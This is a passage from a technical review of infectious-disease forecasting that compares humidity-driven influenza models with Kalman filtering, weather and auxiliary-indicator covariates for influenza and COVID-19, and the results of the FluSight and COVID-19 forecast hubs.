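q is specific humidity, the kilograms of water vapour in a kilogram of air. The value of a, −180, comes from laboratory measurements of virus survival. Setting b to ln(R₀max − R₀min) makes R₀ equal R₀max in completely dry air and approach R₀min as the air becomes more humid.

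Pei and Shaman (2017) simulated one outbreak in *Counteracting structural errors in ensemble forecast of influenza outbreaks* with an R₀max of 3.79, an R₀min of 0.97 and an infectious period of 2.27 days, which makes b about 1.04. On a dry winter day with 2 grams of water vapour per kilogram of air (q = 0.002), R₀ is 2.94. On a humid summer day with 15 grams (q = 0.015), R₀ is 1.16. If half the population is susceptible, R_t is 1.47 on the winter day, and infections double about every 3.4 days. On the summer day, R_t is 0.58 and infections decline.

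With these values, influenza could spread in summer only if more than 86% of people were susceptible. In *The use of ambient humidity conditions to improve influenza forecast*, Shaman, Kandula and colleagues (2017) use this threshold to explain why a new pandemic strain can cause a summer outbreak when ordinary seasonal strains cannot.

The same change in humidity has a larger effect in dry air. One extra gram of water vapour lowers R₀ by 11% in the winter example and by 3% in the summer one. An ordinary VAR or ARIMAX model would miss this difference and have to estimate the effect of humidity from past cases. The compartmental model takes the value of *a* from laboratory work and has to estimate only the upper and lower limits of R₀.

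### Weekly corrections with a Kalman filter

Surveillance doesn't measure how many people are susceptible, and R₀max, R₀min, D and L are uncertain too. The Columbia researchers estimate all of these from weekly case reports with an ensemble Kalman filter, a method that weather forecasters also use. One version works as follows, with invented numbers:

1. The forecaster starts 300 copies of the model with different random values for S, I and the parameters, and runs each forward by a week. On average they predict 400 new cases per 100,000 people, with a standard deviation of 100.
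2. The surveillance system reports 600 cases, with a typical error of 50. The filter weights the two figures by how precise they are, 20% for the model and 80% for the report, so the corrected average is 560.
3. The filter shifts all the copies so that they average 560, and reduces their standard deviation from 100 to 45.
4. In the original copies, 100 more cases went with 1,000 more susceptible people and an R₀max that was 0.05 higher. The average has risen by 160 cases, so the filter adds 1,600 susceptible people and 0.08 to R₀max.
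5. The forecaster runs the corrected copies forward to the next report, or further ahead to make a forecast.

An ARIMA model with a moving-average term adds part of its latest error to the next forecast. The filter also uses its error to adjust its estimates of the number of susceptible people and the transmission rate, which changes how fast forecast cases grow.

These corrections let a simple model follow changes that it does not represent. Suppose schools reopen and contacts rise by 10%. The model has no term for schools, but new infections depend on β multiplied by S, so 10% more susceptible people would have the same immediate effect. When reported cases exceed the predictions, the filter raises S, R₀max or both until modeled cases grow about as fast as reported cases. The forecast for the next week or two can then be accurate even though the model's explanation is wrong. The peak is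 harder to forecast because the model may now include too many susceptible people.

The filter reacts only after the reports have changed, so it can't anticipate a school holiday, but a modeller who knows the dates can add a term for it. Ben-Nun, Riley and colleagues (2019), in *Forecasting national and regional influenza-like illness for the USA*, chose from 32 versions of a compartmental model for the 2016–17 season, most often selecting ones with terms for both humidity and school holidays. They chose subjectively, so their selections don't show how much either term helped.

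Frequent corrections matter most before the peak. Pei and colleagues found that small errors in S and I grow exponentially early in an outbreak but stay fairly stable after the peak. The filter can also underestimate uncertainty. If its copies of the model become too similar, it gives new reports too little weight, so forecasters artificially widen the spread among the copies each week.

### Average humidity did better than observed humidity

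Shaman and colleagues tested the humidity term on 95 US cities over ten influenza seasons between 2003 and 2015, leaving out the two affected by the 2009 pandemic. They combined four compartmental models with four filters and averaged the 16 forecasts. They did this with four treatments of humidity:

- no humidity, with R₀ constant during each forecast
- the humidity observed each day, including days after the forecast date
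- the average humidity for the date, from 1979 to 2002
- observed humidity up to the forecast date and the average after it

A forecast of the peak week counted as accurate if it was within one week, and a forecast of the peak's height if it was within 25%. One to four weeks before the predicted peak, including humidity made 3.8% more of the peak-week forecasts and 4.4% more of the peak-height forecasts accurate. Forecasts using average humidity were accurate more often than those using observed humidity, by 4.4% for the peak week and 2.6% for its height.

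The team also ranked the four treatments by their error for each city and week, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). The mean ranks were:

| Humidity in the model | Peak height | Peak week | Cases, next 2 weeks | Cases, next 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average for the date | 2.36 | 2.33 | 2.35 | 2.36 |
| Observed, then average | 2.32 | 2.34 | 2.42 | 2.43 |
| Observed | 2.43 | 2.45 | 2.54 | 2.56 |
| None | 2.89 | 2.88 | 2.69 | 2.64 |

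Average humidity for the date is the same every year, so it works as a seasonal term. The model without humidity has no information about the season. Observed humidity adds each day's departure from that average, and this made the forecasts worse, even though it included measurements that a real forecaster could not have had. The improvement therefore seems to come from the season, much as temperature in the Mexican dengue models mostly indicated the time of year. Another curve with a winter peak might have worked equally well, but the team didn't test one.

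Daily humidity may still affect transmission. The team also simulated epidemics in 61 cities using observed humidity, so that daily changes did affect transmission, and then forecast them. Forecasts using average humidity again ranked first or tied for first most consistently. A few dry days may change infections too briefly for the filter to separate their effect from noise in the case reports, so weather can affect transmission without being useful for forecasting.

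Humidity improved forecasts of the peak more than forecasts of cases in the next few weeks. Two to four weeks before the predicted peak, the model without humidity often had the smallest error in forecasting near-term cases. The results for the 95 cities are also not independent, because all the case estimates came partly from Google Flu Trends, which used a single algorithm to infer influenza-like illness from searches. Shaman and colleagues acknowledge that this may have exaggerated the statistical significance of the differences.

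### Rain, wind and air pressure in Quanzhou

Weather added even less to a SARIMA model in Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), *Improving influenza prediction in Quanzhou, China*. Quanzhou is a subtropical coastal city where influenza-like illness has a second, smaller peak in summer. The team modelled the weekly percentage of clinic visits that were for influenza-like illness, using 2016–2023 for training and 2024 for testing. They tried adding every combination of air pressure from the same week, wind speed from the same week and rainfall from two weeks earlier.

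| Weather in the model | AIC | RMSE, 2024 | Mean percentage error, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 747.9 | 1.03 | 32.33% |
| Rain | 739.4 | 1.00 | 31.94% |
| Wind | 743.4 | 1.03 | 32.12% |
| Rain and wind | 739.6 | 1.01 | 32.17% |
| Pressure | 737.6 | 1.06 | 33.36% |
| Pressure and rain | 735.5 | 1.04 | 33.23% |
| Pressure and wind | 738.0 | 1.07 | 33.41% |
| All three | 735.9 | 1.05 | 33.34% |

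Every combination of weather variables lowered, and so improved, the AIC. But the four models with the lowest AIC all included air pressure, and all four forecast 2024 worse than the model with no weather variables. The model with the lowest AIC used pressure and rain, and its forecasts were slightly worse.

Air pressure may have been partly a proxy for winter. In the raw data, higher pressure went with more illness (a correlation of 0.22), but high pressure went with less illness in a separate analysis that controlled for the time of year.

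Rain was the most useful variable, but it lowered the percentage error by only 0.39 percentage points. Pan and colleagues call the improvement significant without reporting a test of the difference. Rain alone was also the best of seven combinations in a single test year. They appear to have forecast all of 2024 at once. If so, the model must have used rainfall measured during 2024, because the lag was only two weeks.

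A linear rain term may also have been unsuitable, because the team's separate analysis linked 4–16 mm of rain to more illness and more than 21 mm to less.

Changes unrelated to weather were probably a bigger problem. Influenza-like illness fell from 3.46% of visits in 2016 to 1.24% in 2020 and then rose again, which Pan and colleagues attribute mainly to COVID-19 restrictions and their removal. Without weather variables, the SARIMA model's mean percentage error rose from 18.7% in training to 32.3% in 2024, and adding them made little difference, whichever ones were used.

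Relative humidity was not significantly correlated with illness in Quanzhou, so the team left it out. The Columbia group had also left humidity out of its models for subtropical places.

### Mechanistic and statistical models on the same seasons

Kandula, Yamana and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of mechanistic and statistical methods in forecasting influenza-like illness*, compared real-time forecasts for the US and its ten health regions in 2016–17. Their mechanistic model was an SEIRS model with average humidity and a Kalman filter. Their statistical forecast averaged two methods that look for past seasons resembling the current one. They also combined eight models of both kinds. The mean percentage errors were:

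| Forecast | Mechanistic | Statistical | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks ahead | 20.4% | 19.5% | 19.3% |
| Three weeks ahead | 25.1% | 22.8% | 22.8% |
| Four weeks ahead | 29.0% | 24.9% | 25.4% |
| Peak height | 16.5% | 13.5% | 12.9% |

The statistical forecast had smaller errors than the mechanistic one for all four targets. But when the team scored the probabilities each method assigned to different outcomes, the mechanistic model was the best of the three at two and three weeks.

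The mechanistic forecasts also depended on human judgement, because the weekly filter evidently couldn't correct all of the model's errors. In regions with large outbreaks, the model ran out of susceptible people while cases were still rising, so the team added more by hand. When they reran the season without the changes made during it, the mechanistic model's four-week error rose to 32.7% and the statistical model's fell to 23.1%.

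Recent data mattered more than humidity had in the earlier study. Official figures arrive about a week late, so the team estimated the missing week from Google searches and other online data. Without that estimate, the four-week error rose from 32.7% to 45.7% for the rerun mechanistic model, but only from 23.1% to 23.8% for the statistical model.

One season is a small sample. *A collaborative multiyear, multimodel assessment of seasonal influenza forecasting* (Reich, Brooks and colleagues, 2019) compared 22 models from five institutions over seven seasons, 2010–11 to 2016–17. Each model's score is the average probability it gave to the outcome, counting values within half a percentage point, or within one week for timing, as correct. The table compares the three best statistical models, one of them a SARIMA, with the three best compartmental models.

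| Target | Statistical | Compartmental |
|---|---|---|
| One week ahead | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| Two weeks ahead | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Three weeks ahead | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Four weeks ahead | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Start of the season | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Peak height | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Peak week | 0.34 | 0.32 |

The differences are small, and the largest is hard to interpret. Reich and colleagues did not count Columbia's one-week forecasts as mechanistic because they came from a statistical model of Google searches. This apparently left only one compartmental model in that row. An SIRS model with a Kalman filter was the best of all 22 models for the four short-term targets combined. Across all targets, it scored similarly to the SARIMA model.

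Errors in the first published data could matter far more than the type of model. When the first figure for a week was 2.5 to 3.5 percentage points too low, forecasts based on it scored 0.29 lower on average. Revisions that large were rare, but about 10% of first figures were later revised by more than half a percentage point.

The scores are also similar because the two types of model have much in common. In a compartmental model with a Kalman filter, the filter uses statistics to correct the model's errors every week. Counts of influenza-like illness also include other infections and depend on who decides to see a doctor, and an influenza transmission model represents neither of these factors.

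### FluSight since the move to hospital admissions

In 2021–22, the CDC's FluSight challenge switched its forecast target from influenza-like illness to hospital admissions with laboratory-confirmed influenza. *A Decade of the Center for Disease Control and Prevention′s FluSight* (2026) found that no type of model was consistently best over the years. Statistical models generally did better than mechanistic and machine learning ones while the target was influenza-like illness, but there has been no consistent difference since the switch.

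The amount of past data may explain the change. US records of influenza-like illness go back to 1997, but national data on hospital admissions were new. Andronico, Paireau and Cauchemez (2024), in *Integrating information from historical data into mechanistic models for influenza forecasting*, note that statistical models rely heavily on data from past epidemics, while mechanistic models usually start afresh each season. A short record would therefore hurt statistical models more.

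*Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis, Webber and colleagues, 2024) reports each model's weighted interval score (WIS) relative to that of persistence. The type of model was a poor guide to accuracy. The best and worst models in 2022–23 were both mechanistic, with MOBS-GLEAM scoring 0.61 and the worst scoring 1.88. MOBS-GLEAM had scored 1.02 the season before. Carnegie Mellon University's statistical model was more consistent, scoring 0.74 and 0.67 in the two seasons.

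Four statistical entries in 2021–22 had "VAR2" in their names, presumably for vector autoregression with two lags. All did worse than persistence. The two whose names indicate that they also used COVID-19 data had relative scores of 1.30 and 1.39, better than the 1.53 and 1.54 of the other two. All four came from one team in one unusual season, so they are weak evidence about VAR in general.

Another measure of illness helped more clearly in 2024–25, when Delphi, Carnegie Mellon's forecasting group, added emergency department visits to an autoregression of hospital admissions. The resulting equation uses values of both series from one and two weeks earlier, much like one equation of a VAR. Emergency visits improved the score more than Google searches for symptoms or wastewater data did.

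A team's experience may also matter. The ten-year study found that teams with more years in the challenge tended to be more accurate, significantly so in four seasons. For example, the model in *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* ranked tenth of 17 on relative WIS in 2022–23 and was among the top models two years later, after its developers refined it. But less successful teams may be more likely to drop out, which would produce the same correlation.

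The CDC also combines the teams' forecasts, usually by taking the median. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts for influenza* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026) reports that this combined forecast had a lower WIS than persistence for national admissions, by 30% in 2022–23, 26% in 2023–24 and 44% in 2024–25. The margin was probably larger in 2024–25 partly because admissions swung more, which makes persistence less accurate. *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes* reports that the 2024–25 season had two peaks and more than 50,000 admissions in its worst week, compared with fewer than 30,000 in each of the previous two seasons.

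Combining models did not make forecasts reliable during sudden changes. When admissions rose steeply in November 2022, the combined forecast's 95% intervals for one week ahead contained only 29% of outcomes across the states. The intervals for four weeks ahead contained 15% in their worst week that season. The following season, coverage was also lowest around the peak, on 30 December 2023, according to CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*.

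## COVID-19 in US regions: symptoms, searches, mobility and weather as covariates

Several of the dengue studies changed the model and the covariates at the same time, so it was hard to tell which had improved the forecasts. McDonald and colleagues forecast COVID-19 case rates in 306 US regions from past cases alone, then added one other series at a time to the same equation. Because only the covariate changed, their study is the cleanest test of what a covariate adds to these forecasts.

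### One equation, with and without a signal

The regions are groups of counties that share the same hospitals. The smallest has about 125,000 people and the one containing Los Angeles more than 10 million. McDonald and colleagues tested five extra series, which they call signals:

- the share of outpatient visits for COVID-like symptoms, from one set of insurance claims
- the same share from a second set of claims
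- the share of outpatient visits with confirmed COVID-19
- the share of people in a Facebook survey who knew someone ill in their community
- Google searches about loss of smell or taste

The team chose these because people usually notice symptoms, search for them or see a doctor before a positive test reaches the official count, or at about the same time.

Let Y(t) be the average number of daily cases per 100,000 people over the past seven days, and X(t) the signal. The forecast for *a* days ahead is

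Y(t+a) = α + β₀Y(t) + β₁Y(t−7) + β₂Y(t−14) + γ₀X(t) + γ₁X(t−7) + γ₂X(t−14)

The β and γ terms are ordinary regression coefficients, not the rates in an SIR model. The version without a signal leaves out the three γ terms. To produce ranges, the team estimated the equation for seven quantiles of the forecast distribution, from 2.5% to 97.5%. They did this for each of 15 horizons, from 7 to 21 days, so each model required 105 regressions on every forecast date.

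The right-hand side has the same form as the case equation of a two-variable VAR, but there is no second equation to forecast the signal. Suppose a weekly VAR for cases C and signal X is C(t+1) = 0.9C(t) + 0.5X(t) and X(t+1) = 0.6X(t). Substituting one week's forecasts into the next gives C(t+2) = 0.81C(t) + 0.75X(t). A direct two-week forecast estimates the 0.81 and the 0.75 from data two weeks apart. If the VAR's equations are right, the VAR needs less data to reach the same answer. If its signal equation is wrong, the error carries over into the case forecast, which the direct forecast avoids.

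All the regions share one set of coefficients, which the team re-estimated every day from the latest 21 days of data. Each fit uses 6,426 observations to estimate seven coefficients, whereas Wang and colleagues' national VAR uses roughly 240 observations to estimate 41. The observations are far from independent, because the seven-day averages overlap and cases in neighbouring regions rise and fall together. Still, pooling the regions makes such a short window possible, and the short window lets the coefficients adjust to changes in testing and behaviour. They adjust more slowly at long horizons, because fitting a 21-day-ahead forecast means relating the last three weeks of cases to data that are three to eight weeks old.

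### Modest gains, mostly when cases were flat or falling

Between 9 June and 31 December 2020, all six models had a lower average weighted interval score (WIS) than persistence. The best models improved on it by about 20% at short horizons and about 10% at three weeks. The signals account for only part of this improvement, since the model using only past cases also beat persistence. McDonald, Bien and colleagues report in *Supplementary Information for Can Auxiliary Indicators Improve COVID-19 Forecasting and Hotspot Prediction?* that adding a signal improved the score in most regions, usually by 2.5% to 10%.

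Confirmed COVID-19 visits and one of the two symptom series from insurance claims improved forecasts most at short horizons, while the survey helped most at long horizons. The other symptom series made almost no difference.

The team also divided the results by whether cases were rising by at least 25% a week, falling by more than 20%, or in between. The signals helped mainly when cases were flat or falling, when health departments least need a warning. When cases were rising, forecasts with insurance data were often worse than those from past cases alone, probably because the signals tended to move ahead of cases less clearly in rising periods than in flat and falling ones. Even so, all six models beat the persistence baseline by a wide margin during rises because, unlike the baseline, they could use three weeks of cases to continue recent growth.

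Google searches were the only signal that improved the average forecast when cases were rising. This is also the study's least realistic result, because a forecaster at the time could not have reproduced it. Google published its search data at least a week late in 2020, but the team used the final values with no delay, arguing that the lag was avoidable. Google also withheld data where there were few searches, to protect privacy. This left about two-thirds of the regions without a value, and the team entered zero for them.

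The gains were smaller than high correlations had suggested. In *An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators*, Reinhart, Brooks and colleagues (2021) compared several signals with case rates across US counties. The Facebook survey had the highest correlation on most dates, even though it asked people about their neighbours' health and not their own. But a signal can track the epidemic closely and still add little information beyond the case counts.

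Even an uninformative input can improve a forecast, because it may shrink the estimated coefficients on past cases and make the forecasts less erratic. McDonald and colleagues checked for this by replacing each region's three signal values with three from a randomly chosen region and date, while leaving its past cases unchanged. The scrambled signals brought practically no improvement, so the real ones must have contained useful information. Most of the gains were also statistically significant in Diebold-Mariano tests. The gain from confirmed COVID-19 visits was one exception when measured by the ordinary average score, although it was among the largest at short horizons.

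For whole states, only the search signal clearly improved the forecasts at every horizon. State counts are less noisy than regional ones, so past cases alone give a good forecast. A second series may help a small region partly by averaging out some of the noise in its case count. If so, covariates like these would probably add even less to a national forecast.

The state model without signals was competitive with the best entries in the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Similar autoregressions, pooled across states, are still among the best individual models for US COVID-19 hospital admissions, according to *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*.

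Covariates help more when the target comes later in the course of an illness. People usually go to hospital before they die of COVID-19, so hospital numbers give early warning of deaths. Toutiaee and colleagues fitted a VAR to daily US deaths and the numbers of patients in hospital, in intensive care and on ventilators. Over horizons of 1 to 14 days, its average percentage error was 18.0, against 22.5 for a SARIMA model of deaths alone. The two models also handled the weekly cycle differently, so the hospital data may not explain the whole gap. For influenza, *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting* (2026) found that data on influenza-like illness improved forecasts of hospital admissions from nearly every type of model tested.

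### Why the data have to be as old as the forecast

McDonald and colleagues could run a realistic test because their group had saved every version of the data. For each figure, the database that Reinhart and colleagues describe records when the visits or tests took place and when the figure came out. Researchers can use it to reconstruct the data that were available on any past day.

The first figure from insurance claims typically differed from the final one by more than 10%, and revisions took about 30 days to bring it within 5%. Case counts can also jump when a backlog is reported. On 16 July 2020, San Antonio reported 4,810 cases that had built up over the previous two weeks, which added about 690 a day to the seven-day average for a week. The final data can spread such a backlog over the days it belongs to, so testing a model on them can leave out the spike. The backlog did not affect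 the Facebook survey, which had about 350 responses a day in the same county.

Late claims can also make estimates too low. Suppose that 100 cases a day normally corresponds to 5% of visits being for COVID-like symptoms, but the first reports show only 4% because some claims are still missing. A model trained on complete data would then estimate 80 cases. Training on vintage data solves only part of this problem, because the training window combines corrected older weeks with an uncorrected latest week. McDonald and colleagues suggest estimating the final value of each claims signal before using it, which should be feasible because late claims follow a fairly regular pattern.

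When the team repeated the experiment with final data instead of vintage data, the scores appeared up to 10% better. At seven days ahead, every model's WIS was at least 8% worse on vintage data than on final data. This included the model without signals, because case counts are revised too. The difference shrank at longer horizons, which depend less on the last few days of data.

The 8% distortion is about as large as the gain from adding a signal, and it affected some signals more than others. The two symptom series from insurance claims, which measure the same thing, performed about equally well on final data, but one was clearly better on vintage data because its early figures needed less correction. A covariate that improves forecasts by a few per cent on final data may therefore not help in practice.

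### A regression derived from the SIR equations

All five signals are signs of illness. They show that infections have already risen, whereas mobility and weather might help to explain why they will. The economist Daniel Wilson, of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, used both to forecast cases in more than 2,000 US counties. Wilson (2021), in *Weather, Mobility, and COVID-19*, starts from the SIR model in steps of one period:

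I(t+1) = I(t)[1 − γ + β(t)s(t)]

Here s is the susceptible share of the population. Wilson sets the period at 10 days, roughly the time he assumes people stay infectious. Everyone infectious in one period has then recovered by the next, so γ is 1 and the equation becomes I(t+1) = β(t)s(t)I(t). Applying it h times and taking logarithms turns the product into sums:

ln I(t+h) − ln I(t) = Σ ln β + Σ ln s

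Each sum runs over the h periods from t to t+h−1. The susceptible share is (1 − c)(1 − 0.95v), where c is the share of people infected so far, v is the share fully vaccinated and 0.95 is the vaccine's efficacy in trials.

A forecaster doesn't know the future values of β or s. Wilson replaces the sum of ln β with a linear combination of mobility, temperature and rain, using the latest value of each and three earlier ones. He holds c and v at their latest values, so each adds the same amount in every period. With a constant for each county and a term for recent growth, the forecasting equation is

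ln I(t+h) − ln I(t) = county constant + ρ × recent growth + mobility terms + weather terms + θh ln(1 − c) + h ln(1 − 0.95v)

Wilson uses reported cases to measure I and estimates a separate regression for each horizon from 10 to 70 days, so the model forecasts each horizon directly, as McDonald and colleagues' model does. Economists call this method local projections and often use it in place of a VAR.

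FRBSF Economic Letter's *Where Is the U.S. COVID-19 Pandemic Headed?* (2021) describes the model as a hybrid. It takes its overall form from SIR, but most of its coefficients come from least squares, as in an ARIMAX model. This helps with the vaccination term. Vaccinations were zero for almost the whole training period, so Wilson takes the term's coefficient of 1 from the SIR equation instead of estimating it. When 10% of a county is vaccinated, the term lowers the 30-day forecast by 26%.

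County data also provide the variation in mobility that the regression in the lockdown example needed. In March 2020, mobility fell sooner and further in San Francisco than in Phoenix, and Wilson's estimates rely on differences like these. A 10% increase in his main mobility index was associated with about 9% more infections 60 days later, when the effect was largest.

The immunity term is harder to interpret. If health departments counted every infection, θ would be 1, but at 30 days the estimate in the forecasting model is 8.6. Wilson explains this by saying that many infections never become confirmed cases. But in a county where 8% of people had a confirmed case, 8.6 infections per case would mean that almost 70% had been infected. Part of the coefficient probably reflects the timing of waves, because a county that has just had a large wave has many past cases and, usually, falling numbers,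 whether people have become immune or merely more careful. Wilson acknowledges that θ partly reflects how case rates are correlated over time. The forecasts need not suffer as long as waves keep ending in the same way, but this correlation weakens his conclusion that immunity from infection was the main cause of the decline in early 2021.

### How accurate the county model was

Wilson checked one past forecast at each horizon, all for periods ending in about mid-February 2021. The national figures below are population-weighted averages of the county figures. Wilson gives no baseline, but a rough one can be calculated from the actual changes in his table by assuming that the growth rate of the previous ten days continues. The last column converts the root mean squared error for counties into a factor, so 1.6 means that a forecast was typically too high or too low by a factor of about 1.6.

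| Days ahead | Wilson's forecast | Constant growth | Actual change | Typical county error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −31% | −25% | −31% | 1.3 |
| 20 | −50% | −46% | −49% | 1.5 |
| 30 | −63% | −34% | −62% | 1.6 |
| 40 | −64% | +152% | −67% | 1.7 |
| 50 | −50% | −48% | −59% | 1.8 |
| 60 | −36% | +42% | −64% | 2.4 |
| 70 | −23% | – | −62% | 2.7 |

The national forecasts were very accurate up to 40 days, and they beat constant growth at all six horizons where a comparison is possible. The 40-day forecast is the most impressive because it was made around the peak in early January and predicted a steep fall. Constant growth does especially badly at that horizon, partly because many health departments closed over New Year and reported the missing cases afterwards, which made recent growth look faster than it was. A forecast from 17 November 2020 predicted that cases would rise for about 40 more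 days and then decline. They peaked about ten days later than predicted.

County forecasts were much less reliable. Forecast and actual growth across counties had a correlation of 0.44 to 0.68, so the model gave some idea of where cases would fall fastest, but its forecasts were not accurate enough for a single county to use in planning.

The seven forecasts are also a narrow test because they all end in the same winter decline. The *Economic Letter* includes a later forecast, starting from 27 March 2021, that daily infections would fall by 71% in 30 days, from about 18 per 100,000 people to 5. In late April the country was still reporting about 16 per 100,000. The *Letter* had warned that new variants could slow the decline, and in its alternative scenario, which assumed weaker immunity and a stronger effect of mobility, infections rose at first. Wilson later submitted 60 forecasts to the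 COVID-19 Forecast Hub, the last in May 2022.

### Weather over two weeks and over a season

Wilson's estimates for temperature depend heavily on how the regression treats the season. One version has a separate constant for each date, which removes the effect of anything that affected all counties at once. In that version, a maximum temperature of 55°F instead of 50°F is associated with about 4% fewer infections 30 days later, but the estimate is not statistically different from zero. The forecasting version can't include constants for future dates, and without them the same temperature difference is associated with 11% fewer infections. Much of temperature's contribution to the forecast may therefore reflect the time of year, as in the dengue and influenza models.

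Mobility complicates the estimate further, because people go out more in good weather. In an earlier version of the paper, *Weather, Social Distancing, and the Spread of COVID-19*, Wilson (2020) warns that leaving out either weather or mobility is likely to bias the estimate for the other. The estimated effect of temperature also depends on which measure of mobility the regression includes.

In *Weather drives variation in COVID-19 transmission and detection*, Rising, Linsenmeier and De Menezes (2023) used 2020 data from 4,564 countries and smaller areas. They compared unusually warm or cold days with other days in the same place and week to remove the effect of season. Each extra degree Celsius lowered the daily growth rate of infections by 0.24 percentage points, which would be almost impossible to see in a week of case reports.

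The effect of lower temperature can become large if it lasts. If the temperature is 5°C lower for 90 days, the daily growth rate is 1.2 percentage points higher throughout, and infections end up e^(0.012 × 90), or 2.9, times as high. This matches the 190% increase in confirmed cases given in the abstract, but the main text has "almost twice as large", which seems to be a slip. The calculation assumes that the full 5°C drop comes on the first day. If the temperature instead falls steadily by 5°C over the three months, the increase is about 72%. Both figures also assume that people don't become more careful as cases rise.

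Weather data can improve a two-week forecast much less. Even a sudden 5°C drop would raise cases by only 18% after two weeks. If the temperature is falling steadily, it drops another 0.8°C in that time, which adds about 1% to cases. As with dengue, recent case counts already reflect much of the earlier weather. Wang and colleagues forecast no more than about a month ahead, so the weather data in their VAR probably added little beyond indicating the season.

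Weather could matter a great deal for a seasonal outlook, but its effect is very uncertain. The 95% interval for temperature runs from a 0.75-point fall in daily growth per degree of warming to a 0.27-point rise. After 90 days at 5°C below normal, there could be anywhere from 70% fewer cases than at normal temperatures to 29 times as many.

Rising and colleagues also fitted an SEIR model to separate weather's effect on transmission from its effect on testing, because tests detected a slightly larger share of infections in warm weather. In that model, R₀ was only about 0.007 higher in winter than in summer. With an infectious period of about eight days, that difference would add roughly 8% to infections over 90 days, so compounding does not explain the 190% figure that appears with it in the abstract. The 190% figure comes from a different model. The SEIR simulations suggest that weather had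 a moderate effect overall, changing the peak number of cases in 2020 by 10% on average.

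## Many models scored on the same targets: the COVID-19 forecast hubs

Small comparison studies usually test a few models, all set up by one team that may favour one of them. A forecast hub avoids this by collecting forecasts from many independent teams before anyone knows the outcome, then scoring them all the same way. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub began collecting forecasts of deaths in April 2020 and of cases in July. In *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) evaluated about 9.7 million of the hub's case forecasts, submitted up to December 2021.

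### How a forecast hub works

Every week, each team submits forecasts in a standard format. For cases, the US hub asked for seven quantiles for each place and week. A quantile is a value that the outcome should fall below with a stated probability. The seven quantiles give a median and the limits of 50%, 80% and 95% intervals. Lopez and colleagues scored forecasts one to four weeks ahead against the counts that Johns Hopkins University compiled.

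The hub's baseline is a form of persistence forecast. Its median for all four weeks is the latest weekly count, and its intervals reflect the past errors of such forecasts.

Teams join late, drop out or skip weeks, so their average scores aren't directly comparable. A team that stopped before the Omicron wave would look better than one that had to forecast it. Lopez and colleagues therefore compared each pair of models only on the forecasts that both had made. They averaged the ratios of each model's weighted interval score (WIS) to the other models' scores, then divided by the baseline's average. The result is the relative WIS, and a value below 1 means the model beat the baseline.

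The hub also combines the forecasts into an ensemble by taking the median of the submitted values at each quantile. If five teams' central forecasts are 900, 1,000, 1,100, 1,200 and 9,000 cases, the ensemble's is 1,100. Their mean would be 2,640 because of one team's mistake. The European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues describe in *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*, started with means and later switched to medians.

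### US case forecasts in 2020 and 2021

Lopez and colleagues kept 26 models from 24 teams that had submitted regularly. About 97% of the 9.7 million forecasts were for counties, 280,132 were for states and territories, and 5,136 were for the whole country. All the forecasts covered the same 73 weeks and the same few waves.

Seven of 22 entries beat the baseline for states, and 11 did so nationally. Both counts include the hub's own ensemble. Six entries beat it at both levels. According to the teams' short public descriptions, they were:

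| Entry | Kind of model |
|---|---|
| LNQ-ens1 | Combination of three machine learning models |
| COVIDhub-4_week_ensemble | Median of the teams' forecasts |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | SIR-type model with infection rates learned from recent data |
| CU-select | SEIR model of linked counties, from Columbia University |
| LANL-GrowthRate | Statistical model of the growth rate that allows for falling susceptibility |
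| Microsoft-DeepSTIA | Neural network built on SEIR assumptions |

Four of the six models use SIR ideas, but this doesn't show that SIR-type models forecast better, because the list leaves out how many models of each kind failed. Lopez and colleagues also found the model descriptions too brief to tell which features mattered. None of the six is a plain ARIMA model or a VAR. Wilson's county model also took part but is not among the six.

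Only three of the 26 models assumed that distancing or other behaviour would change during the forecast period. One was CU-select, and the others were UCLA-SuEIR and DELPHI, which had also done much worse than persistence in Germany. The other 23 could still follow changes in behaviour once those changes had affected the data.

LNQ-ens1 had the best scores by most measures, and it was the only entry whose 95% intervals contained at least 90% of outcomes at every geographic level. But its forecasts ended in June 2021, before the Delta wave. The pairwise method corrects its relative WIS for the missing period, but its coverage figure excludes the Delta and Omicron waves.

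Most other models' intervals were far too narrow. Some entries' 95% intervals contained as few as 23% of outcomes, and no entry's 50% intervals contained more than 36%. Coverage of the 95% intervals fell below 50% during the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. In November 2020, even the ensemble's one-week state forecasts had coverage below 50%. After these repeated failures, the CDC stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set it posted, case counts fell outside the ensemble's 95% intervals in most places at every horizon.

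### How a flat forecast can win while cases rise

Most teams scored worse than the baseline in growing and shrinking phases, although the baseline never predicts a change. Lopez and colleagues attribute this to the baseline's wider intervals. Suppose a state has 1,000 cases this week and 2,000 two weeks later. A team forecasts 1,300, with a 95% interval of 1,150–1,450. The baseline forecasts 1,000, with an interval of 300–1,700. The team correctly predicts a rise and its central forecast is closer, but its interval is too narrow. Its WIS, calculated from the median and this one interval, is therefore worse, at 605 against 557 for the baseline.

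The teams also tended to see changes late, for the reasons the 2020 lockdowns illustrate. Lopez and colleagues classified a forecast as a confident prediction of a rise if its whole 50% interval was above the latest case count. These forecasts were most common for weeks when cases were peaking.

Forecasts for large places beat the baseline by more than forecasts for small ones did. Chance affects case counts more in a small county, where one outbreak in a nursing home can double the weekly count. But local forecasts are the ones local health departments need most.

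Lopez and colleagues repeated the analysis without the weeks that states later revised, then without weeks that contained unusual spikes, and the main findings barely changed. Reporting errors are therefore unlikely to explain the poor performance, though teams still had to build their forecasts on flawed data.

### Why ensembles of unlike models do well

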